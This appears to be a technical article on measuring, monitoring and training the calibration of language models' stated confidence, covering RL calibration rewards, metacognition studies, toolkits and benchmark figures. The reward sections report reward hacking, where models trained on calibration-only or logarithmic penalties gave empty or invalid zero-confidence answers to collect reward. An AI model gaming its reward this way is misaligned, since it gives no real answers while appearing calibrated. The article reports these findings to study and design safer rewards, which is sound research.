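The same principle gives a simple monitor for right-or-wrong labels. Suppose an answer has a corrected confidence of p, and the team worries that the true accuracy has fallen to q. The stake is multiplied by q/p if the answer is right and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is wrong. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.89 and each wrong one doubles it. If the model is still calibrated, the average factor is exactly 1. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 70 labelled answers. A second bet, with q above p, can detect underconfidence.

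A full monitoring procedure could work as follows:

1. **Write down what the map promises.** Record the model version, the prompt, the kind of questions, the largest acceptable error and what happens if the error exceeds it. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes a similar record called a "probability contract".
2. **Keep a fixed set of labelled questions.** *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends running such a set again whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops. Free-text answers will need new labels each time, because the model may answer differently.
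3. **Label a random sample of live answers.** The fixed set can't reveal that users have begun to ask different questions. The sample should include answers below the threshold, since otherwise the team would never learn that the system had become too cautious.
4. **Update the running bets with each new label.** A separate pair of bets for each main group can catch errors that cancel in the average. With ten bets in all, an alarm level of 200 instead of 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%.
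5. **After an alarm, send more answers to people and collect new labels.** Fit a new map on some of them, then use the others to compare the new map, the old map and the raw scores. Switch only if the new map has a better Brier score.

The main difficulty is getting enough labels. If people can label only ten answers a week, the monitor in the example would need about seven weeks to detect a ten-point fall in accuracy. A team that can't wait that long has to label more answers or keep the threshold high enough that it could tolerate a fall of that size.

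## Training a model to report better confidence

A fitted correction can repair calibration but usually leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. Training the model can in principle improve both. Training requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, and usually thousands of questions with known answers.

Many recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

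### Adding confidence to the reward

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the confidence the model states, so the model earns no extra reward for reporting doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q. The reward is

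z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The penalty is the squared error used in the Brier score. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

If a model reports confidence q in an answer that is right with probability p, its expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model still gets more reward for answers that are more likely to be right. For example, suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the model reports those probabilities as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. Reporting 0.9 for A would reduce its expected reward to 0.27.

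The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, the expected reward for honest confidence is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a model can reach that maximum most easily by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the calibration penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

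### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Some other penalties also favour honest confidence but can make a deliberately wrong answer more profitable than an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward at q = p is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

When p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0, so an honest attempt is worth more only when p is above about 0.65. Fewer questions have this problem with a larger reward for correctness, but no finite reward eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

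The squared penalty causes the same problem if its weight is too high. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that any weight above 1 is unsafe. With a weight of 2, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct receives an average reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5.

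Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. A model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, it soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. With the squared penalty, it made real predictions and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The prompt told the model it could give the invalid answer, so the loophole was easy to find. On ordinary factual questions, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty did not collapse in this way, and its accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points lower than with the squared penalty. However, Tan and colleagues report that models exploited unsafe rewards on some questions in practical data sets.

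Even among safe rewards, the choice can affect whether the remaining errors lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Models trained on them tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

The RLCR reward can also be interpreted as an average score for decisions to accept or reject an answer. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, while a rejected answer scores 0. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that averaging this score over every t from 0 to 1, then doubling it, gives exactly the RLCR reward. For example, a correct answer with confidence 0.8 scores 0.96 under both calculations. RLCR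 thus gives every threshold equal weight, although a product may use only one.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer many of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models on correctness alone, with and without a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that estimated confidence. The "Elsewhere" figures in the table are averages over six other data sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

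| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
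| Mathematics, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03, about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the 1,000 test questions. The classifier was better at ranking answers to mathematics problems, but it was less useful on other tasks and required running a second large model.

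The results are weaker outside the training domain. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the mathematics version had an average Brier score of 0.28 on other tasks, which is worse than the 0.25 from always reporting a confidence of 0.5.

Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

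*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found some transfer to new tasks. Training a model only on mathematics, with a similar squared penalty, made its confidence much better calibrated on SimpleQA. The paper concludes that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. Results described below suggest a narrower explanation, that the model learned to detect when its answers were inconsistent.

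### When the stated confidence barely moves

The proof for RLCR identifies the best possible behaviour, but training may not reach it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. Supervised training from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031.

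*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. Before training, the three models it examined gave a confidence score below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores a model produces, and it pushes the model towards each score in proportion to how often the model already uses it.

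Suppose an answer is right half the time, and the model reports a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1%. The reward is higher for 0.5, but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model used both scores equally often.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

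Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for right ones and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the average target across all the responses is 0.6. They use equal numbers of responses for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range of scores. The model learns confidence from every response but reasoning only from correct ones. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods they tested.

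Accuracy can also suffer. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the weight of the squared penalty mostly traded accuracy against calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the two goals can conflict during training. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence, rewarding correctness makes high-confidence responses more common. This raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it.

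### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to improve on RLCR by having the model report two numbers, its confidence in the answer (q) and its confidence in the reasoning (r). They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

- λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are adjustable weights. The aim is to allow high confidence in an answer only when the model also trusts the reasoning behind it.

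They trained both methods on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and six other data sets.

| Model and test questions | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, RL-ARC | Brier, RLCR | Brier, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
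| Qwen3-8B, other | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

RL-ARC also lost less accuracy than RLCR. On mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 59.5% after correctness-only training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC.

However, the extra penalty means that honest confidence no longer earns the highest reward. If both weights are 1, the best confidence in an answer is

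q = p / (1 + p(1 − p)),

which is 0.40 when p is 0.5 and 0.83 when p is 0.9. The reward therefore encourages underconfidence. This can improve measured calibration on new tasks, where trained models tend to be overconfident, without making the scores more informative. That seems to be what happened with Qwen2.5-7B on other tasks, where the ECE fell but the AUROC stayed at 0.54. The gains in AUROC for Qwen3-8B are better evidence that attention to the reasoning helps.

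Testing the two penalties separately showed that the penalty for wrong answers accounted for the improvement in ECE on other tasks. In theory, this penalty alone gives a model no reason to change q, since the model could avoid it by always setting r to 0. Perhaps the model learned to lower both numbers together.

### Training a model to give several answers

A single confidence score doesn't show what else the answer might be. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences.

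They trained Qwen3-8B separately on medical diagnosis, programming and HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. For comparison, they sampled three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. On the medical cases, which can have several acceptable diagnoses, the new method found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 for ordinary RLCR, and used 63% fewer tokens. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55%. Both methods gave well-calibrated confidence in the first answer.

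On HotpotQA, the ECE for the first answer was 0.31 with the new method and 0.13 with ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the three answers included a correct one only 27% of the time. The reward discourages this, but the model still did it after training. Adding a "none of these" option might help.

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that, even without training, asking for probabilities over the possible answers can give better calibration than asking for a single score, particularly in smaller models.

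### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

A model with better confidence scores may have learned to recognize its errors, or it may have learned a simpler cue that usually goes with them. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested these possibilities with ten open-weight models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning.

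For each question, they computed two quantities from the probabilities the original model gave to the options:

- **Accuracy** is the probability of the correct option.
- **Consistency** is 1 minus the entropy of the probabilities, divided by its maximum. It is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. So when a model reliably picks the same wrong option, its consistency is high but its accuracy is low.

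Yax and colleagues trained each model, together with a linear probe on its activations, to predict the model's accuracy from the question and options alone. They held out whole topics for testing. Before training, the models' verbalized confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The trained probe's correlation was 0.73.

They then checked whether the trained confidence had a higher correlation with accuracy or with consistency. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

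| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model's confidence was high when it consistently chose the same option, whether that option was right or wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even on questions it almost always got wrong.

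The subjects seem to differ because of how similar the test questions were to the training data. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the training data included harder multiplication and easy addition. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were less similar to the other medical topics. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed their consistency there too.

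The researchers also measured each test question's distance from the 100 most similar training questions. Confidence tended to be closer to accuracy on nearby questions and closer to consistency on distant ones, with a correlation of 0.49. The arithmetic questions may account for much of this pattern. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, the models' advantage on arithmetic largely disappeared, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07.

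Training a model to match its confidence to the consistency of its answers is still useful, because consistent answers are right more often. It may also be the best a model can do on an unfamiliar topic, where false beliefs can be internally indistinguishable from true ones. But it won't reveal errors the model makes consistently.

These findings may not apply fully to RLCR. The models in this study had to judge a question before answering it, whereas a model trained with RLCR can examine its reasoning and answer, so it might notice some consistent errors.

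### Checking a trained model

As with a fitted correction, holding out whole topics or data sets is better than holding out random questions, because the model may have trained on very similar questions and learned how accurate it is on them. For example, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on science, mathematics and trivia, then tested them on new questions from those subjects and on common misconceptions, medicine and law. Results for familiar and unfamiliar subjects should be reported separately.

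Testers can also look for the blind spot directly, even if they can't see token probabilities:

1. Sample ten answers to each test question.
2. Keep the questions on which at least nine of the ten agree.
3. Compute the AUROC of the trained confidence on those questions alone, using the most common answer.

If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the trained confidence does not help find errors the model makes consistently. The training may still be worthwhile because the trained confidence can replace repeated sampling and takes less compute, but finding those errors would require an outside source.

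It also makes sense to compare the trained model with the original model plus a fitted correction, using the same labelled questions. If training improves ECE but not AUROC, the correction may work just as well without the risk of changing the model's answers.

When Damani and colleagues added a short round of supervised training before RLCR on mathematics, calibration improved but accuracy on other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the final answer field. Adding a short instruction about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

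## Available software and public tests

Free software can produce confidence scores, measure their calibration and correct them, but it does much less to check the labels or monitor a system after release.

### Packages that produce confidence scores

LM-Polygraph's project page, *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models*, lists 37 methods in version 0.5.0, the latest release. Nine need only the model's output text, and the others need token probabilities or access to the model's internals. The package can run an open model directly or call any service with an OpenAI-compatible interface.

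Most of these scores are not probabilities. In the page's example, the answer "President of the United States" has an uncertainty of −6.5. The page attributes this number to mean token entropy, which can't be negative. LM-Polygraph's *Basic usage* gives the same number for a different method, so the number is probably left over from an older example. Users should first check what range a method's scores have and whether high or low is good.

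*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to convert uncertainty scores to a range from 0 to 1. Linear and quantile scaling use no labels, so they can't calibrate the scores. Quantile scaling, for example, gives the middle answer about 0.5 whether the model is right 30% or 90% of the time. The other two methods use labelled answers. One is a form of histogram binning, and the other is a version of isotonic regression that keeps the answers ranked in the same order.

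Their benchmark also shows that the best method depends on answer length. It scores each method by how quickly average quality rises as a system discards its most uncertain answers, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). For answers of one or two characters, the probability of the whole answer scored 0.71, and a method that checks whether sampled answers imply each other scored 0.64. For answers of 211 to 1,000 characters, they scored 0.26 and 0.63, respectively. These results come from two older open models with 7 and 12 billion parameters.

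UQLM, from the US company CVS Health, is easier to use with commercial models. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes four families of methods: agreement among samples, token probabilities, judgements by other language models, and weighted averages of these. All return a score from 0 to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, UQLM's page for version 0.6.8 (November 2026), also lists methods for computer code and long texts. The long-text methods score each claim separately and can remove claims that score below a chosen threshold.

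A score between 0 and 1 can still be badly calibrated. UQLM can use labelled answers to tune the weights in its averages, but it tunes them to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the resulting scores may still need recalibration. By default, the model that wrote the answers also grades them against the answer key during tuning, so it is safer to supply a separate grader.

Software updates can also change the scores. According to CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026), updates in March and April 2026 corrected the calculation of one long-text score and the way the package read token probabilities from Llama models. A test record should include the package version as well as the model version.

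### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, offer ready-made uncertainty heads for open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. An uncertainty head is a small add-on network that estimates whether each claim in the main model's text is false. It uses the main model's token probabilities and its attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones. The main model stays frozen, so its answers don't change.

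Each head was trained on claims from texts, such as biographies, that the model wrote. GPT-4o split the texts into claims and labelled each one, which cost about $100 per model for the responses to 3,300 prompts. These results are for a head trained only on biographies, using a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. They are measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when false claims are ranked above true ones.

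| Topic | Random ranking | Best method without training | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The head was useful on new topics, though an older trained probe scored 0.35 on landmarks. Adding other topics to the training data barely helped. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims, the head may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. These figures measure only ranking, so users still have to test calibration. For newer open models, SpanUQ provides similar probes, including four for Qwen3.

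### Tools for measuring and correcting scores

Other packages take an existing table of confidence scores and labels as input. relplot, the smooth ECE package mentioned earlier, also draws a bootstrap band around the curve in its reliability diagram. The package index DepScope lists it at version 1.0.3. The *Top-level API* for reliably describes a calibration report with bootstrap intervals, which use 2,000 resamples by default. *Calzone* (Fan et al., 2025) presents another package for measuring calibration, with intervals for the reliability diagram.

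Tax and colleagues released version 0.1.5 of MCGrad in June 2026. MCGrad corrects scores and can also compute the cumulative-difference measure, with p-values, for the whole data set and for each segment. It can plot a calibration curve for each segment as well. Woo and colleagues proposed checking accuracy and calibration by category, which a tester can do without a special package by grouping the table by category and computing both figures for each group.

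For recalibration, calibre offers alternatives to isotonic regression that keep more of the original ranking. In calibre's example, isotonic regression reduced 2,000 distinct scores to 82.

### A worked example from UQLM

CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* shows how to generate and correct confidence scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,500 trivia questions, and each answer's length-adjusted probability served as its confidence score. A smaller Gemini model graded the answers against an answer key. The demo fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 questions and tested it on the other 500, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 48% correctly.

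| Measure on the 500 test questions | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.905 | 0.493 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.031 |
| Brier score | 0.421 | 0.233 |
| Log loss | 2.587 | 0.793 |
| Largest gap in any bin | 0.511 | 0.500 |

The correction removed nearly all the measurable calibration error, since an ECE of 0.031 is within the range we would expect by chance on 500 questions. But the corrected scores are not very informative. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.48 would produce a Brier score of 0.250, only slightly worse than the corrected scores' 0.233.

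The log loss is worse than the 0.692 from that constant score, probably because isotonic regression gave a few answers a score of exactly 0 or 1 and some of those scores were wrong. Software usually caps the penalty for each such error at about 35, so two errors would add 0.14 to the average over 500 questions. This would also explain why one bin still has a gap of 0.5. Limiting the scores to between 0.02 and 0.98, as suggested earlier, would prevent most of the damage.

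### Testing a support assistant with two packages

Suppose a company wants to test the confidence scores of an assistant that answers customers' questions. It has 2,000 randomly chosen questions from the previous month, with correct answers written by its support staff. The company could use UQLM to produce and correct the scores, and MCGrad to look for errors in the scores for particular groups of questions.

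1. **Collect the answers.** UQLM can generate answers itself, but that would test the underlying model without the company's search system and documents. It also accepts existing answers, so the team runs each question through the assistant six times, for a total of 12,000 runs. The first answer is the one to score, and the other five are for comparison.
2. **Compute the scores.** Support answers are several sentences long, so the team chooses a method that checks whether the answers contradict each other instead of one that requires exact matches. It leaves off the option that replaces the first answer with the most common one, since customers would see the first.
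3. **Label the answers.** UQLM's grader compares each answer with the staff's answer. The team also has people label 200 of them without seeing the grader's verdicts, to estimate how often the grader is wrong.
4. **Correct and test the scores.** The team fits Platt scaling on 1,000 questions and uses UQLM to compute ECE, the Brier score and the signed gap on the other 1,000.
5. **Check groups of questions.** The team gives MCGrad the corrected scores and labels for the second 1,000 questions, with columns for the product, the customer's language and the type of question.

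The last step could change the conclusion. Suppose every corrected score is 0.80, and the assistant is right on 65% of the 300 billing questions and 86% of the 700 others. Overall accuracy is then about 80%, so UQLM's figures would show almost no calibration error. But MCGrad's figures for each segment would show the assistant overconfident by 15 percentage points on billing, more than six times the standard error.

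The team could then fit a separate correction for billing questions or use MCGrad to adjust all the scores. Either way, it needs new labelled questions to confirm that the fix works, because it has already used the second 1,000 to find the problem. It also has to decide how to treat refusals, how high a score must be for an answer to go out without review, and how to detect if the scores stop being accurate.

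### What a practitioner must still build

In this table, "none" means the documentation describes no such function. Potato is a labelling tool that can have a language model label agent trajectories and compare the model's labels with blind human judgements.

| Function | LM-Polygraph | UQLM | Other tools | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting scores | 37 methods | Agreement, token probabilities, judges, averages | Uncertainty heads for some open models | Rules for refusals and missing scores |
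| Labelling answers | Text-quality measures, GPT-4 labels for claims | Language model grader | Potato | Correcting for the grader's errors |
| Calibration measures with intervals | Squared error, no intervals | ECE, Brier score and others, no intervals | relplot, reliably, MCGrad | Noise floor for ECE, resampling of whole questions |
| Slice discovery | None | None | MCGrad, from features the user supplies | Choosing features, confirming errors on new data |
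| Coherence tests | None | None | None | Writing related questions and comparing the answers |
| Agent trajectories | None | An example of use with an agent framework | Potato, for labels | Recording confidence at each step, measuring calibration by step |
| Recalibration | Binned and isotonic | Platt and isotonic | MCGrad, calibre | Testing on whole topics or later dates |
| Monitoring | None | None | None | Labelling live answers, raising alarms |

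The most urgent gap is the lack of a check on the grader, because every later figure depends on its labels. Vashurin and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels for claims with human labels and found that GPT-4's were 98% accurate in English but 89% accurate in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Running the same grader several times is no substitute for human labels because, as *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out, repeated grading doesn't measure all of the grader's mistakes.

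The statistical gaps are easier to fill. The noise-floor simulation and the running bet for monitoring each take at most a few dozen lines of code, though monitoring also needs a steady supply of labels. Coherence tests and agent tests take more work. For coherence tests, someone has to write questions whose probabilities must be consistent with each other, and for agent tests, someone has to change the agent to record its confidence after every step.

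### What public tests report

Public calibration results are harder to find than accuracy results, and they go out of date quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) asked models to state their confidence in each answer and found low accuracy and poor calibration. The best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

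A rise in accuracy from 8% to 74.2% would greatly reduce calibration error even if models were no better at judging their answers. A model that always states a confidence of 0.9 is overconfident by 82 points at the lower accuracy but by only about 16 at the higher one. To show that a newer model judges its answers better, a public test would also have to report AUROC or compare the model's Brier score with that of a constant confidence.

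Laboratories' own calibration figures need similar care. The calibration curve in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* used token probabilities on a multiple-choice exam, so it is a poor guide to the confidence that a current reasoning model states in words. To be useful, a calibration figure in a system card (the report a laboratory publishes about a new model) would need to come with the source of the confidence values, the questions, the number of answers and the treatment of refusals. The ConfidenceBench results also showed that newer models are not always better calibrated.

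### Why a guessing rate is not a calibration error

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly. The firm's November 2026 article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

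These are large differences, and they matter to anyone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one. But the rate doesn't depend on what confidence the model gives its answers. Suppose two hypothetical models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and differ only in what they do with the other 400:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses | 236 | 16 |
| Refusals | 164 | 384 |
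| Guessing rate | 59% | 4% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 72% | 97% |
| Confidence stated for every answer | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.27 |

Model B rarely guesses but is underconfident by 27 points. Model A is perfectly calibrated, even though it guesses far more often. A system could use A's scores as accurate probabilities, but not to identify which answers are wrong. With other confidence scores, the calibration results could be reversed.

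The guessing rate measures how often a model answers a question when it lacks the needed information. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is most useful alongside accuracy.

### Why a public score can't replace a test on one's own data

A model's confidence may hardly change between tasks even when its accuracy changes a lot. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured stated confidence in 12 combinations of model and product catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99.4%. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident therefore depended mostly on the catalogue, which a public score on other questions can't reflect.

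Changes to the prompt didn't have consistent effects either. On Yelp businesses, one revised prompt raised a Llama model's average confidence from 75 to 86 and its accuracy from 87% to 98.5%. The same prompt lowered a Claude model's confidence from 67 to 53 while its accuracy rose to 91%, which left it badly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.38.

Public results could also lead a team to expect the wrong kind of error. Many show overconfidence, but *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) found underconfidence in a medical task. A language model assigned each patient's treatments to successive lines of therapy, and experts reviewed its decisions in stages. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.278 and consistently overestimated the number of errors remaining among unreviewed patients.

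The team wanted to bring the remaining error down to 5%. The actual error reached that level after experts had reviewed 63% of the patients, but estimates based on the model's confidence did not reach it until they had reviewed 84%. With 1,000 patients, trusting those estimates would have meant about 210 unnecessary reviews. Lowering the confidence scores to correct for the overconfidence seen in public tests would have made the estimates even worse.
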